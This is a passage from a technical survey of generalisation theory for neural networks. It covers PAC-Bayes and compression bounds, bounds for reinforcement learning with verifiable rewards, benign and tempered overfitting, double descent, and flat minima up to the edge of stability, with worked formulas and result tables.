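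Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which again gives a data set as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on fresh points was low and fell as the training set grew. They conjecture that SGD generally finds solutions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new inputs but prevent uniform convergence.

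The result covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between risk and average loss in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make existing techniques purely one-sided. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the method can still do part of the work. They compare the trained predictor w with a surrogate q, a similar predictor that is easier to analyse, and split the generalisation gap into

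R(w) − L(w) = [R(w) − R(q)] + [R(q) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L(w)].

Uniform convergence then only has to control the middle term. In the linear example, q could be the classifier without w₂. This classifier has very few weights and still fits the training data, and direct calculation shows that its risk is close to that of the original. Negrea and colleagues analysed a closely related example in this way, as well as linear regression with more features than observations. In the regression problem, the surrogate is the solution that training would have reached if the labels had contained no noise. They proved that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor but works for the surrogate.

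This counters the claim that uniform convergence is of no use, but it does not give a numerical bound for a real network, because nobody has the noise-free labels and controlling the first term required knowledge of the data distribution.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace membership of a class with a measure of distance. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution P over weights, the prior. After training, one chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, which is often a Gaussian centred near the trained weights. The guarantee covers a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Let R(Q) and L(Q) be the population risk and training loss averaged over these draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

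R(Q) ≤ L(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights drawn from Q. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². In that case, a divergence of 5,000 nats means the centres are 100σ apart. A larger σ reduces the divergence but adds more noise to the weights, so L(Q) stays low only if the network still performs well with that noise. Without any noise, the divergence from a Gaussian prior would be infinite.

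The proof uses a different measure of distance between two error rates a and b, kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). For fixed weights, the expected value of exp(n·kl(L(w), R(w))) over random training sets is at most 2√n. P does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds after averaging over P, and by Markov's inequality this average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. A general inequality, E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)], then carries the result from P to any Q. Because kl is convex, it follows that

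n·kl(L(Q), R(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

Since kl(a, b) is at least 2(a − b)², solving for R(Q) gives the bound with the square root.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 9. A divergence of zero then adds 1 percentage point to the training loss, 5,000 nats adds 22 points, and 50,000 nats adds 71 points. At 100,000 nats the bound is vacuous. When the training loss is low, solving the kl inequality directly gives a tighter bound. With L(Q) = 0 and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound is 9.5% instead of 22%.

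Langford and Caruana computed such bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the approach to networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained a network with SGD to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9 in MNIST, reaching almost zero training error. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which do not depend on the data. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the centre of Q and the amount of noise on each weight. The table shows some of the results, which hold with about 96% confidence.

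| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD (%) | Test error of randomised network (%) | Divergence (nats) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5,144 | 16.1 |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7,861 | 20.1 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8,558 | 22.3 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 201,131 | vacuous |

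These bounds depend on the labels, unlike the classical bounds that the random-label experiment ruled out. They are still at least about five times the randomised network's actual error, and they tend to rise with network size while test error hardly changes. They also apply only to the randomised network built around the one SGD produced, not to the SGD network itself.

### Compression bounds

A compression bound guarantees low risk for a network that fits its training data and has a short description. Choose a code for describing networks before seeing the data, and let C be the number of bits needed to describe a network h. Give each network a prior probability P(h) that roughly halves with every extra bit, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to it with a failure probability of δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ. With the penalty that Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derive in *Non-vacuous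 Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the result for a loss between 0 and 1 is

R(h) ≤ L(h) + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where the description ends. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound above, this bound applies to a single network with fixed weights.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a description of 1,000 bytes adds 24 percentage points to the bound. To add only 5 points, the description has to fit into about 43 bytes. No useful image classifier can be described from scratch in so few bytes, but its difference from a starting network that does not depend on the data can be. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 and extended it to language models in 2024. They restricted training to a small number of adjustable values, rounded these to a few levels and encoded the result efficiently.

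Language models raise a further problem because the bound requires a loss with an upper limit. Their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the next token, has none. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of a uniform distribution over the V possible tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the limit is about 22 bits per token.

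Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that this compression makes the language model substantially worse. Their method leaves the model unchanged and counts the features it uses internally. They identify these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With about 50,000 evaluation samples, their bound is non-vacuous for two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but argue that this would give no insight into the model's structure. Their bound is therefore weak evidence for their explanation, because a frozen model would have a good guarantee on those samples whether or not its features were sparse.

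The same mathematics applies to prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats each possible instruction to a language model as a hypothesis and uses a language model's probability for the instruction as its prior. Short, natural instructions have a high prior probability, so they add little to the bound. On a hate-speech classification task with at most 160 examples per prompt, the instruction "Is this hate speech?" gave the best result, with a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. Guessing at random between the two answers gives an error of 50%, so the bound is only just informative. A bound computed from 160 held-out examples would be about 8.5 percentage points above the error measured on them, at the same confidence.

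### Bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by letting it attempt problems and rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution of an equation or code that passes its tests. Zhu and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights trained this way.

The model samples its tokens at random, so its reward varies even on a fixed problem. Zhu and colleagues expressed this sampling as a deterministic function of the problem and some random numbers drawn independently of the model. The bound then has to account for randomness in both the choice of problems and these numbers. The effect of the random numbers becomes small if the model answers each training problem many times, and they used 64 answers per problem.

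In one experiment, researchers started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and trained "teachers" in the usual way. They then trained a "student" to imitate each teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Describing a student's changes took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

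In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems, the calculated loss is 7.7 points for the draw of the problems and 1.0 for the random numbers. Measuring the student's accuracy on only 4,096 of the problems adds another 2.2 points. For database queries, with 2.5 million problems and a description of similar length, the total loss is only 6 points.

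The prior is valid only if the original model did not learn from the same problems. This is hard to check because the mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024 and the model appeared in 2026. The guarantee also applies only to the student, not to the more accurate teacher. Holding back 4,096 mathematics problems would have removed less than 1% of the training set and given a margin of about 2 percentage points for either the student or the teacher.

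### Certifying a simpler network

Most of the bounds so far apply to a compressed or randomised network instead of the one people want to use. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, transfer a guarantee from one network to another. Let f be the target network and h a surrogate with a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

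R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f(x) ≠ h(x)).

The last term does not involve the correct label, so one can estimate it by running both networks on unlabelled inputs that neither has seen and counting how often they disagree. Exact binomial probabilities then give an upper bound on the disagreement rate that holds with high probability. The argument holds for any architecture of f and any training method.

The table shows the resulting bounds (%) on the target's error rate at 99% confidence, averaged over five runs. The target is a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10.

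| Kind of surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Randomised, with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Trained on examples chosen by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Measured test error of the target | 0.50 | 5.84 |

Two earlier kinds of bound that apply to the unmodified target were much looser. One was above 86% on both data sets, and the other, based on the size of the weights, exceeded 100% by many orders of magnitude.

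On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%, and allowing for its disagreement with the target added another 15 points to the bound. Much of this is double counting, because when the surrogate is wrong and the target is right, the example counts both as a surrogate error and as a disagreement, although the target made no mistake.

Bazinet and colleagues trained the best surrogate in the table on a random part of the training data and used the rest as a test set. The bounds for the PAC-Bayes surrogates are similar. Their prior came from training on 20% of the data for MNIST and 60% or 70% for CIFAR-10, and only the remaining data were used for the bound. The divergence between prior and posterior was then about 5 nats and 2 nats, compared with thousands in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments. A divergence of 2 nats means that the network barely changed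 in response to the remaining data, so those data work almost like a test set. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 also improved little, if at all, after its initial training on half of the data. These bounds are tight mainly because most of the learning happened on examples that were not used to compute them.

If labels are available, it is better to use them. The CIFAR-10 disagreement set had 9,000 to 10,000 images, and testing the target directly on them with their labels would give an error bound of about 6.4% instead of 17.4%. The method is more useful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, or when someone wants to replace one network with another. Bazinet and colleagues compared language models that classify product reviews with versions whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. In the best cases, they could guarantee that rounding raised the error rate by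 no more than about 2 percentage points.

### Which measures track generalisation

A loose bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with the true generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 complexity measures, some taken from bounds and others from earlier experiments. Some measures looked promising, but others failed surprisingly. According to Bazinet and colleagues, measures based on the size of the weights sometimes moved in the opposite direction to generalisation.

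An average over many networks can hide such failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether each of 24 measures derived from that study predicted the direction in which generalisation changed, checking each measure separately in many environments. Every measure was always wrong in at least one environment. Most correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but that is the easiest case, since nearly everyone would expect more data to help. A measure with a good average score may therefore be unreliable for choosing between two particular networks.

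### Why no bound is tight in every case

Better mathematics cannot remove this problem entirely. Gastpar and colleagues studied methods that estimate the population risk from only the training set and the trained function. They proved that if the class of functions has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such method has an error of at least roughly 12.5 percentage points for some combination of algorithm and distribution. They also showed that these failures affect at least 49% of the combinations they considered.

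A simplified example gives the same figure. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs, the class can label them in any way, and a network fits a training set containing half of them. Its error rate is 0 if its answers on the other half are all right, and 25% if half of those answers are wrong. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so any estimate computed from them is also identical, and must be wrong by at least 12.5 points in one case.

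Knowing the training algorithm helps in some cases. If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, the training loss is a very good estimate of that function's risk. But Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions, no estimate is accurate for every distribution. One such family is the parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in some fixed set of input positions is odd or even. For an algorithm that learns a suitable part of this family, no estimate is always accurate to within 25 points.

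These results are compatible with the PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, which are valid for every distribution but tight only for some. A PAC-Bayes bound is tight if training ends near the prior, so choosing a prior amounts to guessing which problems the network will face. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, and recommend studying specific combinations of the two. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their first theorem covers. The theorem does not affect the use of test sets, because a test set provides information that is not in the training data.

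### What the bounds assume

Every numerical guarantee in this section requires examples to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and dependence between examples can make a bound far too optimistic. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 frames of driving video from 100 separate drives, and the frames within a drive are nearly identical. The test set then has only about 100 independent observations, and the margin at 95% confidence is 12 percentage points instead of 1.2.

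The loss must also have a known upper limit. Anything the bound treats as fixed, such as a prior, a code or a network under test, must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The bound applies to average loss, so a network with a guaranteed error rate of at most 2% could still be wrong every time on a kind of input that makes up 1% of the distribution.

None of these bounds limits R′(w) − R(w), the change in risk when the distribution changes. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail after such a change unless labelled examples from the new distribution are available. If those examples are available and were not used to choose the model, the compression penalty disappears and the guarantee is again the same as that from a held-out test set.

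## When a network can fit noisy labels without harm

Real training labels contain mistakes, and a network that fits its training data exactly reproduces all of them. How much this harms predictions on new inputs depends on the data and on which of the many possible solutions training reaches. Researchers can work out both effects exactly for linear models and partly for neural networks.

### The nearest solution

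Suppose the training set has a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target value 5. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits it if w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and the solutions to this equation form a line. The gradient of the squared loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights in that direction or its opposite.

From (0, 0), descent reaches (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits. From (3, 0), the output starts at 3 and has to rise by 2. Adding t times (1, 2) to the weights raises the output by 5t, so t = 0.4 and descent ends at (3.4, 0.8). This is the solution nearest to the starting point, but it is longer than (1, 2).

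With more examples, every gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the inputs. Vardi (2022) explains in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient descent on any such regression problem reaches the solution nearest to its start. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Gradient descent reaches it even though nothing in the loss rewards short vectors. Researchers call such a tendency to reach some minima rather than others an implicit bias.

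The bias can change even if the set of possible functions stays the same. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trains u and v instead of w. If every u and v starts at the same tiny value, descent reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which in the example is (0, 2.5). If they start at a very large value, it reaches (1, 2) again. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) shows that SGD's loss on such networks follows a predictable curve when there are many weights, even with large steps. The analysis uses a fresh example at every step, so it does not cover repeated training on the same noisy labels.

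### The widest margin

Classification usually uses a loss that has no minimum once the model separates the classes. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the label times the output w·x. If u is positive for every training example, doubling the weights lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w.

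Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. When u is large, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to about e^(−u), so an example with u = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with u = 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the updates and determine the boundary's direction. Unlike in regression, the starting weights stop mattering, because the growing part eventually becomes much larger than them.

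Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the distance from that direction is of order 1/ln t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why long training can keep improving accuracy after training error reaches zero.

A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 12.4% of held-out images after 50 epochs, 9.1% after 400 and 8.9% after 4,000. Over the same period, its loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have been too early. However, most of the improvement came while the network was still making some training errors, so the experiment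 is only weak evidence that a growing margin helps.

The theorem extends only partly to deep networks. Vardi describes results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks qualify if they have no connections that skip layers, which excludes ResNets, and no added constants (biases) beyond the first layer. Once the loss is small enough, gradient descent with tiny steps converges to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin, measured relative to the length of the whole weight vector. That direction need not be even locally optimal.

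Less is known about nonlinear regression. Even for a single ReLU unit trained from zero, no formula that scores weight vectors can identify the solution that gradient descent reaches, although that solution is at most twice as long as the shortest one. The choice of optimiser can also affect which solution is reached. In a small linear example, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent with momentum reached the maximum-margin direction but Adam did not. This does not show whether a network needs a particular optimiser to reach a simple solution.

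### How a linear model absorbs noise

A minimum-norm solution can fit every noisy label and still predict almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which this happens.

For example, suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one important direction and variance 0.0001 in each of 10,000 minor directions. The target depends only on the important direction, plus noise with variance σ², and there are 100 training examples. Random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the minor parts of any two inputs hardly overlap. The solution can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a multiple of that example's minor part to the weights, which barely changes the predictions for the other examples. On a new input, the 100 corrections together add an error whose variance is only 1% of σ². The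 noise weights in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier worked in much the same way.

In general, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the input along uncorrelated directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks, which measure how many directions remain after the first k, giving less weight to the smaller ones:

rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ².

Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k\*/n and n/R_k\* all go to zero as n grows.

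- The ratio r₀/n compares the total variance, relative to the largest, with the number of examples. If it is large, the minor directions absorb the real pattern as well as the noise. In the example r₀ is 2, which is harmless. If each minor direction had variance 0.01, r₀ would be 101 and the weight on the important direction would come out at only about half its correct value.
- The ratio k\*/n is the usual cost of estimating k\* important weights from n noisy examples. Here it is 1/100.
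- The ratio n/R_k\* is the cost of the noise in the minor directions. It is small if these directions far outnumber the examples and have similar variances. Here it is 100/10,000.

The noise adds σ²(k\*/n + n/R_k\*) to the risk, up to constant factors. This is both an upper and a lower bound, so benign overfitting in this setting requires many more weights than examples.

Benign overfitting is rare if the number of directions is infinite and their variances stay fixed as n grows, because the variances then have to shrink from one direction to the next almost as slowly as a finite sum allows. It is much more common if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Adding a little independent noise to every input coordinate can then be enough to provide the minor directions.

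Very wide networks behave almost like linear models near their starting weights, but Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply even there, because it requires the inputs to have independent components. The choice of norm also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that solutions with the smallest sum of absolute weights, like those of some diagonal networks, can overfit benignly on Gaussian data but not on other data, or on other data but not on Gaussian data.

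### Three kinds of overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their excess risk over the best possible predictor as the training set grows.

| Kind | Excess risk as data grow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Goes to zero | Minimum-norm regression under the conditions above |
| Tempered | Settles above zero, but predictions stay better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
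| Catastrophic | Grows without limit in regression, or reaches the level of random guessing in classification | Regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty |

Nearest-neighbour prediction shows why more data may not help. If 10% of labels are wrong, the nearest training example has a wrong label about 10% of the time, however close it is.

In kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large or infinite set of features of the input, the harm from fitting noisy labels depends on how quickly the variances of the features decay. Mallinar and colleagues calculate that if the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, and there is no penalty on the weights, the excess risk settles at (α − 1) times the noise variance. For the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks, with inputs that vary in d dimensions, this is 1/d of the noise variance, or 10% for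 ten dimensions. The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics, but their experiments agree with it closely. A fixed penalty on large weights makes the excess risk go to zero, because the model no longer fits the noise.

They found that ordinary networks trained to interpolation were tempered. In one experiment, they trained a large ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some of the training labels flipped. Test error rose roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels, and it levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Zhang and colleagues had already seen noisy labels raise test error, but this experiment also showed that adding data with the same share of errors does not remove the harm.

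Stopping training early made a large difference. With enough data, ResNets trained on photographs of house numbers came close to zero test error despite many wrong labels, if training stopped at the best moment. On a simple regression task, networks almost reached the best possible risk early in training, then got worse as they fitted the noise.

### The number of input dimensions

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that overfitting in the same kind of network can be tempered or benign depending on the input dimension. The correct label in their task is always +1, but each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. A network with one hidden layer fits all the labels, and they measured how often it wrongly outputs −1 on new inputs.

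In one dimension, suppose a point with its label flipped to −1 lies between two points correctly labelled +1. A network at a local optimum of the margin problem outputs −1 at the flipped point and rises in a straight line to +1 at the next point, so it is wrong on half of that gap. More data make the gaps shorter, but the number of flipped labels grows in proportion, so the total length of the wrong stretches stays about the same. The error is therefore proportional to p, which means overfitting is tempered.

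In high dimensions, training inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, so the network can fit each flipped label separately while its biases keep the output positive nearly everywhere else. The error goes to zero if the dimension exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples, p is small enough, and training gets close enough to the widest margin. Without biases, a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

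CIFAR-10 is far outside this range, since its input dimension is 3,072 and the square of its number of training images (50,000) is 2.5 billion. In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, Kornowski and colleagues found that overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign at much lower dimensions than the theorem requires, though errors remained when p was near one half. Networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units gave almost the same results. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduces the required dimension to a multiple of the number of examples, and proves that overfitting can be benign or harmful in that range.

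High dimension does not always help. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, trained ReLU networks by gradient descent with large steps. Many hidden units ended up with large weights but responded to very few inputs. The mean squared error was about 1.1, compared with 0.055 when they added a penalty on large weights. In high dimensions, a unit can easily respond to only a few examples. This does little harm when the right answer is the same everywhere, as in Kornowski and colleagues' task, but to learn a function that varies, a network has to use patterns that many examples share.

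Liang and colleagues also doubt that theories of interpolation explain much about practical networks, because fitting noisy labels takes so many steps that training often stops first.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error may fall and then rise, as in the classical U-shaped curve, and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit the training data.

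A linear model with many fewer weights than examples cannot fit all the noise, so much of it averages out. With equal numbers of weights and examples, usually only one solution fits, and it has to reproduce all the noise, even if that takes very large weights. If the training inputs vary by only 0.01 in some direction, fitting a label error of 0.5 there takes a weight of 50. With many more weights than examples, many solutions fit, and gradient descent started from zero weights reaches the one with the smallest norm.

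Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, give an exact formula for regression with d independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. Let β be the true weights, σ² the noise variance and λ the strength of a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Let γᵢ² be the sum of squares of the training inputs along the i-th of d perpendicular directions, chosen to fit the data. The excess risk is then the expected value of

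Σᵢ (‖β‖²λ²/d + σ²γᵢ²) / (γᵢ² + λ)².

Without a penalty, label noise adds σ²/γᵢ² to the error in each direction in which the training inputs vary. Near n = d the smallest γᵢ is close to zero, so its term is very large. With a penalty, noise adds at most σ²/(4λ) in each direction. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/‖β‖², whatever the number of examples.

The table shows the excess risk for 500 weights, a noise variance of 0.25 and true weights of length 1. The best λ for these values is 125. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1.

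| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 1.21 | 0.48 |
| 490 | 13.6 | 0.40 |
| 510 | 13.9 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 to 490 examples makes the model about 18 times worse. The best penalty removes this peak. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with an optimal penalty, more data never raise the expected risk in this setting, and larger models never raise it in a related one. They also found a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and uneven noise, so the result does not hold for all data distributions. In their experiments, well-chosen penalties also reduced or removed the peak for convolutional networks.

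### Whether these effects need a new theory

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large models are not unique to neural networks, and that existing theory, mainly PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, can readily explain them. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 whose coefficients are penalised more heavily for higher powers of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson says such a model has a soft inductive bias, because it allows every solution but favours simple ones. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he names the way networks learn useful features as one of its more distinctive aspects.

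The linear results support Wilson's claim that these effects are not special to neural networks. The bounds explain less about noisy labels. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a description of a network that fits them all needs on average at least 0.47 bits per example to record which labels were flipped. Even with unlimited data, a compression bound then cannot guarantee an error rate below about 28% on new examples with the same label noise. Benign overfitting would give 10% and nearest-neighbour prediction 18%, so the bound rules out catastrophic overfitting but cannot distinguish benign from tempered overfitting. Preferring short descriptions does not ensure benign overfitting either. Kornowski and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Manoj and Srebro that always choosing the shortest description that fits the data leads to tempered overfitting.

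## Whether flat minima generalise

Researchers have looked for a property of a minimum itself that would show whether it generalises. The most popular candidate is flatness. A minimum is flat if the training loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

### The hypothesis and the batch-size experiments

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. In a flat region, one can round the weights coarsely without raising the training loss much. The network then has a short description, which allows a good compression bound. Flatness also helps with PAC-Bayes bounds, because adding noise to the weights does not raise the training loss much.

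The best-known evidence comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. They searched around each minimum for the highest training loss they could reach by changing each weight w by at most 0.001(|w| + 1). Their measure of sharpness is the rise in loss, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum and multiplied by 100.

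| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech (TIMIT) | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 30 | 259 |
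| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 13 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The large-batch minima were sharper and had lower test accuracy for all six networks, although the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

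The size of the effect fits the hypothesis less well. On MNIST, the large batch made the minimum about 170 times sharper and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while for the shallow network on CIFAR-100 it made the minimum 9 times sharper and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to fairly sharp minima.

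Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates. With 50,000 examples, an epoch has about 195 updates at a batch size of 256, but only 10 if each batch is a tenth of the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments attributed the accuracy gap to the small number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. Other experiments trained on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by raising the step size in proportion to the batch size and increasing it gradually at the start of training. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes the earlier finding that small batches also moved the weights further from their starting point. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, too, networks whose weights moved further tended to have better test accuracy, so sharpness may be a by-product of whatever makes large-batch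 training worse.

### How the step size limits curvature

There is a simple reason to expect gradient descent to avoid very sharp minima. Suppose the weights are a distance e from a minimum, in a direction in which the loss has curvature h. The loss exceeds its minimum by about he²/2, so the gradient is he. A step of size η changes the distance to

e − ηhe = (1 − ηh)e.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature h must be below 2/η. With a step size η of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, so the weights jump to the other side of the minimum but end up closer to it. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weights move away.

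The training loss can have a different curvature in each direction, and the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives, describes them all. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along a full set of perpendicular directions. Researchers use both as measures of sharpness. Near a minimum, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector, so it can remain there only if the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Theorists call minima that meet this condition stable.

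### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set, the largest eigenvalue usually rose steadily to this limit, 2/η, and then hovered there. The loss kept falling, though no longer at every step. They named this regime the edge of stability.

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee later explained why training does not diverge at the edge. When the curvature S in the steepest direction slightly exceeds 2/η, the weights swing from one side of a valley to the other with growing amplitude x. The loss averaged over the two sides is higher than on the valley floor by about Sx²/2. Gradient descent also reduces this average, by moving along the valley to where S is smaller. This effect gets stronger as the swings widen. Once S is below 2/η, the swings die down and S begins to rise again.

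In equations, let y be the amount by which S exceeds 2/η, α the rate at which ordinary descent raises S, and β the strength of the restoring effect. Each step then gives approximately

x → −(1 + ηy)x and y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

The two effects balance when y = 0 and x² = 2α/β.

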